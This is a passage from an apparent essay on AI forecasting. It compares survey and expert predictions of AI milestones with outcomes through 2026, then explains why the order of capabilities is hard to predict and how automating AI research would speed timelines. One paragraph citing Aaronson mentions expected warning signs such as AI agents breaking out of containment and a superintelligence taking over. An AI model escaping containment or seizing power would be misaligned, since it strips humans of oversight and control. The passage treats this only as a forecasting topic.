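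The measures behind this average varied widely. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario at the end of 2025, while scores on SWE-bench Verified were well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. Lifland and Kokotajlo had also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up programmers when they wrote the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic to calculate that this acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario's dates were therefore too early on most measures, but too late on the acceleration of research, which matters most to its plot.

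The scenario did better on order. It predicted that agents would change programming and research while AI personal assistants were still struggling to find users, and Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that this is roughly what happened in 2025. They were grading their own work, but few people would dispute that programming changed first.

### Ten milestones in order

The 2016 survey allows a longer test of order, because more than ten years have passed and its milestones cover everything from games to robotics. The table below lists ten whose completion is fairly easy to date. The expected years come from the survey's medians. Truck driving was one of the survey's questions about whole jobs, and the other nine were tasks. (A table in the first version of Grace and Salvatier's paper seems to attach some of the job forecasts to the wrong jobs, so the truck-driving date is the one in its abstract.)

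| Milestone | Expected year | Expected rank | First done | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 1 | 2019 (Pluribus) | 1 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 2022 | 2 | Not yet | 8.5 |
| Transcribe noisy speech as well as a typical person | 2024 | 3 | 2022 (Whisper) | 3 |
| Write good Python code for simple tasks such as sorting | 2024 | 4 | 2021 (Codex) | 2 |
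| Assemble any LEGO set from the instructions | 2024 | 5 | Not yet | 8.5 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 2026 | 6 | 2023 (GPT-4) | 4 |
| Do the whole job of a truck driver | 2027 | 7 | Not yet | 8.5 |
| Write a novel or story good enough for the bestseller list | 2049 | 8 | Not yet | 8.5 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 9 | 2025 (DeepSeekMath-V2) | 5 |
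| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | 10 | 2026 (several models) | 6 |

The four unfinished milestones share places seven to ten, so each gets the average rank, 8.5.

A *rank correlation* measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The usual version, Spearman's, starts from the difference *d* between each milestone's expected and actual rank:

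ρ = 1 − 6(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*ₙ²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Laundry folding has the largest difference, 6.5 places, which contributes 42 to a total of 97. With ten milestones the formula gives 0.41, and correcting for ties lowers it to 0.39. The researchers' order was therefore only a little better than a random one. A random ordering would do at least as well about one time in eight.

Comparing the milestones in pairs gives a similar impression. Ten milestones make 45 pairs, and the order is known for all but the six pairs in which neither milestone has been reached. The researchers predicted the order correctly for 26 of the other 39. Guessing would have got 19 or 20 right on average.

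Twelve of the researchers' 13 mistakes about order came from comparing other tasks with physical ones (laundry, LEGO and trucks) or with writing a novel. Among the six milestones that AI has reached, they made only one mistake, expecting speech transcription slightly before Python, and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order is 0.94. They correctly predicted that poker would come before essays, and essays before original mathematics.

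The table also shows the pattern Levermore found in 2023. The survey's medians put six of these ten milestones at 2026 or earlier, and AI has reached six, but not the same six. It has not yet reached the laundry and LEGO milestones, which were among the six expected by now, but it reached the two mathematical milestones decades earlier than forecast.

Some of the entries are debatable. The theorem milestone requires AI to devise theorems as well as prove them, and people still choose most of the problems. Counting that milestone as unmet would raise the correlation to 0.52, as would counting laundry as mastered by robots this year. A different set of ten milestones could change the correlation more. For example, DeepMind's Agent57 beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a well-known Atari set in 2020, earlier than the researchers expected AI to outplay professional testers at every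 Atari game. Levermore nevertheless marked that milestone as unmet in 2023.

### Laundry, trucks and wiring

Laundry folding is the most borderline of the physical milestones. Companies such as Physical Intelligence and Figure have shown robots folding clothes and towels since 2024, but the robots were slower than a practised person, and the milestone requires them to match a shop employee's speed.

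Trucks have come further in practice. The company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a human driver in spring 2025, although it soon put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request. But the survey asked about the whole occupation, which also includes driving on city streets and in bad weather, securing loads and dealing with breakdowns. The expected date is 2027, so the forecast could still prove right.

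The 2023 survey added a question about a machine that installs the wiring in a new home, given only a one-sentence description of the job and the information an electrician would get. The Information has reported that robots struggle to untangle cables, which suggests that machines are still some way from doing this.

Grace and colleagues found that researchers thought AI was 17 years away from wiring a house, 19 from writing a machine-learning paper good enough for a leading conference, 22 from proving publishable theorems, and 27 from solving a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Counting from 2023, AI would wire a house in 2040, write the paper in 2042, prove the theorems in 2045 and solve the famous problem in 2050.

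Respondents most often named computer and mathematical jobs as likely to be automated last (91 mentions), followed by science (77) and healthcare practitioners (56). Construction wasn't in the top five. Machines can't yet do every part of any of these jobs, so nobody knows which will be last. But programming and mathematics have changed more in the past year than almost any other work, and a forecaster who relied on these answers would have expected the first big changes elsewhere.

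### Mathematics in 2026

The run of mathematical results began in May, when OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart that had been open since 1946. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that many mathematicians considered it AI's most significant result so far. Within a week, human researchers had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* lists the next results, including the resolution of a 30-year-old conjecture on 23 July and a 153-year-old one a week later. On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more results.

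In September, OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down under a smooth outside force. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, came in November. In *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, Brune and van Erven (2026) also list an AI-assisted solution of the Navier–Stokes problem without the outside force. They expect people to remember 2026 as "the year in which mathematics changed".

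Hardly anyone had foreseen this. According to Todd, researchers in the December 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2054 for solving a famous problem, four years later than in the 2023 survey, even though the event was less than two years away. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2040. That forecast could still count as right, but it left a 40% chance that AI wouldn't even help much with one by then. Todd himself gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He hadn't expected AI to move so quickly from solving hard problems with known answers to producing new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

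Mathematicians were as surprised as the forecasters. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected their responses to the October release. In it, Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems he thought could hardly be further apart.

One low probability can simply be bad luck, since things with a 7% chance do happen. It is harder to excuse several hundred researchers whose combined forecast was wrong by a factor of nine in 2023 and of about seventeen in 2024. (They expected to wait 27 years and got 3, and then expected 29 or 30 and got less than two.)

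The survey's wording could partly excuse the respondents, because it required AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans". VentureBeat notes that people still chose the targets for many of this year's results and suggested the first approaches. But the survey's examples of suitable problems went beyond the Millennium Prize list, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes AI's work in May on the unit distance problem as a significant autonomous contribution. Even on a strict reading, AI reached this milestone, or something very close to it, more than twenty years early.

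The predicted order of the three was also wrong. Researchers expected AI to wire a house first, then prove publishable theorems, then solve a famous mathematical problem. AI reached both mathematical milestones within a few months of each other in 2026, but it hasn't yet wired a house. The researchers did correctly predict that the two mathematical milestones would come fairly close together.

Computer scientists also made an informal prediction about order. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that a superintelligence couldn't take over the world without warning. They expected AI agents to break out of containment and AI to solve Millennium problems first, and thought that would be the time to panic. So far they have been right that the mathematics would come before any takeover. But they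 assumed that these signs would come late, when everyone could recognise the danger. Aaronson complains that many people now respond by choosing a new sign to wait for.

### Cotra's ten predictions

Ajeya Cotra came third out of 421 people in the 2025 survey, so her forecasts deserve more attention than most. In January 2026 she published ten predictions for the year in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. For each of five kinds of work, she named one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of December and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance. She scored the predictions in August, with a lot of help from two AI models (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

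| Kind of work | Task with an 80% chance | August | Task with a 20% chance | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Play *Slay the Spire 2* like a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding with 100 guests | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
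| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal could publish | Done in spirit |

Her probabilities imply that about five of the ten predictions should come true by the end of the year. By the middle of August about four had, and one more was close, so her probabilities look fairly good. She estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her forecast for METR's 50% time horizon was much too low. She had expected 24 hours by December, and in early March she already considered that too conservative.

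Mathematics was well ahead of her predictions, games and game design were a bit ahead, and logistics and video were about on schedule. She had thought AI was four times as likely to organize a birthday party for twenty children as to produce a publishable paper. If she had treated the two as independent, she would have given only a 4% chance that AI would manage the paper but not the party by December. By August it had more or less managed the paper. Every ability the party required seemed to exist, but she couldn't find a documented case of one, and she was sure she would have heard about the first wedding planned entirely by AI.

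Cotra counted the mathematical result but not the writing, because several people told her that AI agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper by themselves. If the writing matters as much as the proof, her 20% prediction could still be unresolved at the end of the year.

She predicted the order better within each field. The harder task didn't clearly come before the easier one in games, logistics, video or game design. Mathematics may be an exception, because OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, two months before the Olympiad. But no AI could have solved the Olympiad's hardest problem before the organisers had set it.

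### Whether order was harder to predict than dates

In the earlier model of forecasting errors, a common error moves every milestone by the same amount and keeps their order, while separate errors change the order. The ten milestones allow a rough estimate of both. Trucks and the bestseller are excluded because their forecast dates haven't arrived yet. If laundry folding and LEGO assembly both arrive in 2027, about the earliest still possible, the errors in the remaining eight dates range from 33 years too late for mathematical research to five years too early for laundry.

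The forecasts were about seven years too late on average, and the errors varied around that average with a standard deviation of about 14 years. Most of this comes from the two mathematics milestones. Without them, the average error is almost exactly zero and the standard deviation is a little over three years, close to the illustrative figure in the model. With or without them, the milestones' separate errors are larger than the error they share, so order was harder to predict than the average date in the 2016 survey.

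The forecasts were accurate on average because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. Forecasts can be right on average even if every date is wrong, and the predicted date for AI doing original mathematics was off by 33 years.

The forecasts for 2026 show a different pattern. Almost all of Todd's examples predicted slower progress than occurred, because progress of every kind had sped up at once. The errors ranged from enormous in mathematics to slight in the share of work tasks that people do with AI (the usual forecast for the end of 2025 was 4%, and the result was 5.7%). Still, making every date earlier would have fixed much of the problem. Fields that are ahead tend to stay ahead over a year or two, so the main uncertainty is how fast everything moves. Over a decade, the differences between fields have time to grow. That would explain why the short forecasts failed mostly on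 dates and the long one mostly on order, though two sets of forecasts are little evidence for a general rule.

The unfinished milestones affect dates more than order. If robots first match a shop employee at folding laundry in 2027, the 2016 forecast will have been five years too early, and if they take until 2047, it will have been 25 years too early. In both cases, laundry will have come after the proofs. The date errors above are minimum figures for the physical tasks. Some milestones are unfinished only because nobody is trying very hard. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human *StarCraft II* players in 2019 without beating the very best, and DeepMind then moved on to other work.

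The choice of milestones also favours AI. Cotra notes that she picked her tasks partly because they were easy to describe, and that such tasks are also easier for AI. The surveys have the same bias. A proof can be checked and a Putnam paper can be scored, but nobody has written a test for being a good head of department, so the surveys include no milestone for it. AI might become able to do such work very late, which would be another mistake in the expected order, or on time without anybody recording the date.

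The clearest pattern in the record is that forecasters predicted the order of capabilities better within a field than across fields. They ranked tasks within mathematics or games sensibly, and in 2016 researchers put nearly all of the on-screen milestones in the right sequence. They did badly at predicting whether AI would manage a proof before a folded shirt, or a journal paper before a birthday party. A plan that assumes AI will pass olympiads before it does original research therefore relies on a kind of forecast with a fairly good record, but a plan that assumes robots will arrive before automated research, or after it, has no such support.

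## Why the order of capabilities is hard to foresee

The researchers surveyed in 2016 were better at judging the average speed of AI progress than at comparing one kind of work with another. Developers have the same trouble with their own models, because they are best at predicting averages over many abilities.

### Smooth totals and irregular parts

Pretraining loss is the most predictable quantity in AI development. As models get bigger and train on more text, it follows a formula, or *scaling law*:

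*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

*N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), *D* is the amount of text, and *E* is the loss that would remain no matter how large both became. Researchers estimate *E* and the other constants from small models, then extrapolate to large ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that the law holds even for models with 4 million parameters, but only with well-chosen training settings. They could estimate the law reliably when they tried 256 combinations of settings at each size, but not when they tried 16.

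Scores on single tasks are much less regular. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got steadily worse, or showed no clear trend. The pattern could also depend on experimental details. Scores on a test of common sense went up and down in one study but followed a clean trend in another, although both used some of the same training text.

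Averaging over many skills can by itself make overall progress smooth. Suppose a model learns 1,000 equally important skills independently, each suddenly and at an unpredictable time. When each skill has a 50% chance of having appeared, the model will have about 500 of them, give or take 16. Its average score is then predictable to within a couple of percentage points, even though no one can predict better than chance whether it has a particular skill.

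Multiple-choice scoring also makes capabilities harder to predict. The testing software takes the model's probabilities for what comes next, keeps only those of the listed answers, rescales them to add up to 100%, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely the result of each step tracked the amount of computation used in training for each question. On a set of school science questions, the probability of the right answer tracked computation closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. After the rescaling, that was true of only about 40%, and picking a single answer weakened the relationship further.

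Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast because they depend on how a model spreads probability among the wrong answers. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 40% and each of three wrong answers 20%, it is marked correct. If one wrong answer gets all of the remaining 60%, the model is marked wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting how probability will move among the wrong answers. These movements don't cancel out over many questions, because a shift from one wrong answer to another changes the score only when one of them is close in probability to the right answer.

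Recent attempts to predict task scores have done better. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and fitted accuracy directly to computation:

−ln *Q* = *A*/*C*ᵃ

In the formula, *Q* is accuracy, adjusted so that guessing scores zero, and *C* is the computation used in training. Researchers at Apple fitted the formula to smaller models and used it to predict the accuracy of larger ones, trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. Over twelve benchmarks, the predictions were off by two percentage points on average, and by less than six on the worst, a set of mathematical word problems. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learned from other models' records to predict scores on 66 tasks. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for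 a standard S-shaped curve.

These results are good evidence that task scores are at least somewhat predictable. But Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to models that already scored at least five points above chance, and the neural network also uses scores that a model has already achieved. Both methods predict how a skill will improve after it has appeared. The order in which capabilities arrive depends on when each one appears, which is harder to predict.

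Knowing a model's loss in advance is not enough to predict the order in which capabilities will appear. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same text and found that those with equal loss did about equally well on twelve sets of questions, whatever their size. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially in performance. Both findings can be true if performance also depends on the training text, which companies often change. Even when the text stays the same, the first finding implies only that models with equal loss will have similar abilities, so someone still has to build one to find out what those abilities are.

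### What a capability index measures

A *capability index* replaces loss with one number for a model's overall ability, fitted from its scores on many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind Epoch AI's index. They assumed that model *m* scores on benchmark *b*

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* sets how steeply scores rise with ability. The curve is S-shaped. A model far below the benchmark's difficulty scores almost nothing, one exactly at it scores 50%, and one far above it scores nearly 100%.

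The researchers had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their software adjusted each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and steepness together to make the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a small penalty for extreme values. Raising every ability and difficulty by the same amount would leave the predictions unchanged, so they fixed the scale by giving one easy benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. GPT-4's estimated ability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a steepness of 3, the formula predicts a score of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

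The method can compare models that never took the same test, and it shows the best models gaining steadily, by about 0.55 units a year. But the formula assumes that benchmarks have the same order of difficulty for every model, and they don't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a programming benchmark than its estimated ability predicted, while Gemini models did better than predicted on one that uses images. Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do, and that they used one for simplicity.

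The index is also least reliable for the benchmarks that matter most for predicting what comes next. If nearly every model scores close to zero on a benchmark, the scores don't show whether it is slightly too hard or far too hard. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. An index can therefore rise steadily for years without showing which of several unsolved tasks AI will do first. An index built from tests of language models also can't measure how hard it is for AI to fold laundry.

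### Tasks with many steps

A small improvement can make a long task go from nearly impossible to routine. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing *t* steps is *pᵗ*. At 80% reliability it completes ten steps only 11% of the time, and at 98% it completes them 82% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the formula to give the length of task, *H*, that a model completes half the time:

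*H* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing ten steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 3 |
| 90% | 35% | 7 |
| 95% | 60% | 14 |
| 98% | 82% | 34 |
| 99% | 90% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 693 |

Raising a system's success rate on each step from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points to its score on a test of single steps, but lets it manage tasks about ten times as long.

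The order of capabilities is hard to predict because success depends on both the number of steps in a task and the error rate at each step. If AI makes a mistake once in 200 steps on a hundred-step programming job, it succeeds 61% of the time. If it makes a mistake once in ten steps on a ten-step errand, it succeeds only 35% of the time, though the errand looks much simpler. To predict which job AI will manage first, a forecaster needs to know the number of steps in each, the current error rates and how fast those rates are falling, and a score near zero gives very little information about any of these.

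Sinha and colleagues then tested the formula's assumptions and found that they don't hold for real models. They gave each model a list that assigned a number to common five-letter words, then supplied one word per turn and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. Accuracy fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more new mistakes, and using a larger model didn't fix this.

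Letting models reason before answering fixed this problem and greatly lengthened the tasks they could complete. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete four steps in one turn without writing out its reasoning. R1, a version trained to reason, completed more than a hundred, and GPT-5 completed over 2,100. Forecasts extrapolated from models that answered immediately would have been far too pessimistic about long tasks. A model that can notice and correct its mistakes does even better than the formula predicts, so tasks that give clear signs of failure, such as a program crashing, may become possible before shorter tasks that don't.

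### The dispute over emergent abilities

Sudden improvements were already a puzzle in 2022, when *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) named them. The paper called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, which means nobody can predict it just by extrapolating from the smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued a year later, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Quanta Magazine explains their argument using addition. A test that accepts only a completely correct sum gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 50% of the time, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 70% per digit that rises to 17%, and at 90% to 59%. The score appears to jump even though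 the skill improves steadily, and the jump disappears if the test gives credit for each correct digit.

Some jumps in performance remain when the scoring method changes. Du and colleagues tested models on twelve sets of questions. On four of them, covering school and professional exams and mathematical word problems, models did no better than guessing until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores began to rise. For the exams, the researchers also measured the probability that models gave to the right answer, which can change gradually, and found the same threshold.

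Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that combines parts of both views. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, repeating the training hundreds of times at each model size and changing only the random starting point, and then tested them on 40 digits. The results formed two groups, clear successes and clear failures, rather than spreading out evenly. As the models got bigger, the share of successes rose gradually. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they see a jump when a failure at one size happens to be followed by a success at the next.

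They found similar groups when they reset part of an existing language model 80 times and retrained it on news articles and exam questions. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that skills also appear suddenly and at random moments during a single training run, when the model learns which earlier parts of a text to use.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that the choice of scoring explains some emergent abilities but not all. An earlier survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), reached a similar conclusion. That seems right, though much of the evidence for random jumps comes from small models, because nobody can afford to train a leading model hundreds of times.

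Jumps in ability are hard to forecast whichever side is right. If they come from scoring, a smoother measure would have given warning, but only to someone who had chosen it in advance and knew what level the real task required. A sum with four of five digits correct earns partial credit on such a measure but is useless to a customer. If chance decides when a model learns a skill, even a perfect forecaster can give only a probability. The effect of chance should be limited, however, because a large enough model learns the skill nearly every time. Chance could easily swap two abilities that were due within months of each other, but it can't explain why AI could prove theorems before it could do laundry.

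### Human difficulty as a guide

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec described what is now called *Moravec's paradox*: it is far easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts than to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. He argued that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without effort and fail to notice how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is recent and people find it hard, which makes it seem harder than it is.

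The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026) noted that leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count the objects in a picture, reason about physical space or recover from basic errors in long tasks. Researchers call this mixture of strengths and weaknesses *jagged*.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that hiring depends on assumptions that don't apply to AI. An employer hiring an accountant checks her qualifications, but doesn't need to check whether she can find the right drawer or remember what a client said an hour ago. Exams and interviews measure how adults differ and leave out the abilities nearly all of them have. AI systems don't reliably share those abilities, so passing a hard exam is weak evidence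 that an AI can do the easy parts of the job.

Moravec's paradox doesn't reliably predict the order in which AI gains abilities, though. Understanding speech is a form of perception that small children master, yet AI could transcribe noisy speech years before it proved new theorems. The supply of training examples may explain this better than evolution does. The internet holds vast amounts of text and recorded speech, but nobody has recorded what millions of people feel in their fingertips while folding shirts.

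### Practice with automatic marking

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can mark the attempts. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 tries on average, 1,000 tries give it a 63% chance of at least one success, which training can then reinforce. A program that runs code or compares answers with the correct one can mark all 1,000 in minutes, while an expert who spends ten minutes on each would need more than four working weeks. For a task such as planning a birthday party, it would be impractical to test 1,000 plans by carrying them out.

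The record of open models, whose weights anyone can download, fits this explanation. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. For each amount of pretraining computation, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceeded, then checked whether this limit held for newer models. On four benchmarks, it held to within two percentage points. It rose over time in competition mathematics and, to a lesser extent, in following precise instructions. These were also the two areas where models gained most from training after pretraining.

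A program can mark both kinds of task, for example by comparing a final number or counting the words in a reply. But it can also mark multiple-choice questions about facts, and the limit hardly moved on those. This is probably because a model can sometimes find a solution by working at a problem, but practice won't reveal a fact it never learned. Zhang and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, so their results support this explanation only indirectly.

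Whether a computer can check the work on a task may also change. Checking a mathematical proof used to require another mathematician. Proof assistants, programs that verify each logical step, can now do it if somebody writes the proof in a formal language. Simulations can similarly test a robot's skills if they are realistic enough, as they were for Figure's walking robot. Cloth and tangled cables are harder to simulate accurately because they can bend in so many ways. To predict which skills will improve fastest, a forecaster therefore has to predict which tests and simulations people will build.

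### Company choices and unexpected routes

The order in which capabilities arrive also depends on which ones developers choose to build. Ho and colleagues took the differences between Claude and Gemini as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on programming and Google DeepMind on images. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) found a similar split when they asked 30 versions of language models for as many distinct ideas as possible. Anthropic's models did relatively better on scientific questions, such as how to detect a new force of nature, and OpenAI's did relatively better on general ones. The researchers suspect differences in training data or design, but can't tell whether the companies intended the result.

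Companies rarely publish how they divide their training budgets, so outsiders mostly have to infer priorities from results. Programming is probably a high priority because programmers already pay for AI, and a model that writes good code also helps the company build its next model. DeepMind had no comparable reason to keep working on *StarCraft*, and it stopped. Forecasters can't predict such decisions from the difficulty of the task. The first profitable laundry robot would probably attract enough money and competitors to advance robotics by years.

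A forecast can get priorities right and still be wrong about the order because someone finds an unexpected way to do a task. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by examining around 200 million positions a second, and it couldn't do anything except play chess. Hofstadter had expected chess mastery to come near the end of the sequence because he thought it required abilities that turned out to be unnecessary.

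Some capabilities depend on others. A child sits before walking because walking requires control of the trunk, and an AI that can plan a wedding can almost certainly plan a birthday party, because the wedding involves most of the same work. Forecasters have ranked tasks fairly well within a field, probably because the harder task usually includes the easier one. Proving a theorem and folding a shirt belong to different fields, and neither task includes the other, so AI could master either one first.

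Shortcuts also make it harder to tell when AI has gained an ability. Prunty and colleagues warn that a model may pass a psychological test of understanding people's beliefs by matching the questions to similar ones in its training data. Someone who predicted that AI would understand people before it could manage them might then conclude too early that the first half of the prediction had come true.

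### How much of the order was predictable

AI models' strengths and weaknesses do follow patterns. When Prunty and colleagues measured six AI systems on abilities such as memory, planning and spatial understanding, scores varied more between abilities than between companies' models. If most models share the same weaknesses, a forecaster can expect the next model to have many of them too. Mathur and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between general and scientific creativity, so a model that is good at one is usually good at the other. However, the models ranked differently on the two kinds of creativity, and the stronger models' performance varied more from question to question than the weaker models' did.

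Someone who assumed at the start of 2026 that AI would stay weak in the same areas would have correctly predicted that it would still be better at programming than at errands or physical work. Over five years, the same assumption can fail badly. Language models were poor at arithmetic in 2021, and anyone who expected mathematics to remain a weakness would have missed the biggest change since then.

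Asking whether a computer can mark the work would have given the right answer about mathematics. It would also have favoured programming over management, and a publishable theorem over a birthday party. A simple rule applies this idea to the ten milestones from the 2016 survey. It predicts that AI will first manage on-screen work that a program can mark (poker, transcription, Python, the Putnam competition and theorems), then other on-screen work (the essay and the novel), and finally physical work (laundry, LEGO and trucks). The rule predicts the order of 28 pairs whose outcome is known and gets 26 right, compared with 16 for the researchers. Both mistakes involve the school essay, which AI managed before the Putnam competition and original theorems although no program can reliably grade an essay.

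That comparison overstates the rule's accuracy, because it is easy to devise a good rule after seeing the results. Most of its correct answers also have little to do with checkability. Eighteen come from putting physical work last, which Moravec's paradox would have suggested in 1988. On the other ten pairs, the rule and the researchers each got eight right. The researchers could therefore have avoided most of their mistakes by using an idea that was already 28 years old. The main evidence that checkability helps predict the order is the speed of recent progress in programming and mathematics.

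AI doesn't always learn the tasks that a program can mark before the ones it can't. Abundant data can make up for the lack of a marking program, and AI learned to write essays early because pretraining supplied an enormous number of examples. A computer can score *Angry Birds* perfectly, yet AI had not reached the milestone for that game when Levermore checked in 2023, probably because few people were trying.

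Two unfinished physical milestones, assembling LEGO from instructions and folding laundry, allow a small test of the rule. Rigid plastic bricks are easier to simulate than cloth, and a program can compare a finished LEGO model with its instructions, so under the rule LEGO should come first. But far more people would pay for a robot that folds their clothes, and companies are already demonstrating such robots. If laundry comes first, commercial demand will have mattered more than ease of practice.

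## What happens to the timeline if AI research is automated first

When AI research is automated matters to the date of AGI, because an AI that can do this research can help develop everything that AI still can't do. Most other mistakes about the order of capabilities have little effect on the date. For example, it hardly matters whether AI learns to write bestsellers before it learns to fold laundry.

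Suppose that AGI requires twelve more years of research at the ordinary pace, and that research goes five times as fast once AI can do it. If AI learns to do research after two years, the remaining ten years' work takes two, and AGI arrives after four years. If it learns after ten years, AGI arrives after nearly ten and a half. Once AI can do research, two later capabilities that would have arrived five years apart arrive one year apart. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports that some economic models imply a larger speed-up, with many years of progress squeezed into months.

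In the earlier model of forecasting errors, the order of capabilities was independent of the shift common to all their dates. The two are linked if AI research is automated first, because that automation moves the dates of all later capabilities. Someone who doesn't know how early AI will be able to do AI research therefore can't be confident about when AGI will arrive.

### The feedback loop and its brakes

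When AI takes over part of the work of developing AI, such as writing code or running experiments, researchers find better algorithms sooner. They use those algorithms to train a more capable model, which takes over more of the work, and the next improvement may come sooner still.

Whether it does depends on how much each improvement speeds up research and how much harder the next one is to find. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of algorithms takes six months the first time. If each doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast, but the next doubling takes 1.25 times as much work, then each takes five-sixths as long as the one before. Ten doublings take two and a half years, instead of five at a constant pace. If the two numbers are the other way round, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, and ten take thirteen years. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out growth in staff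 and computing power.)

METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Cotra argued from this that AI must already be speeding up the company's researchers far more than twofold, because progress depends on more than their work.

Because effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, the growth rates of the two add up. If algorithms used to improve at rate *a* and training computation still grows at its old rate *c*, doubling the overall pace requires a new rate *a*′ for algorithms:

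*a*′ + *c* = 2(*a* + *c*), so *a*′/*a* = 2 + *c*/*a*

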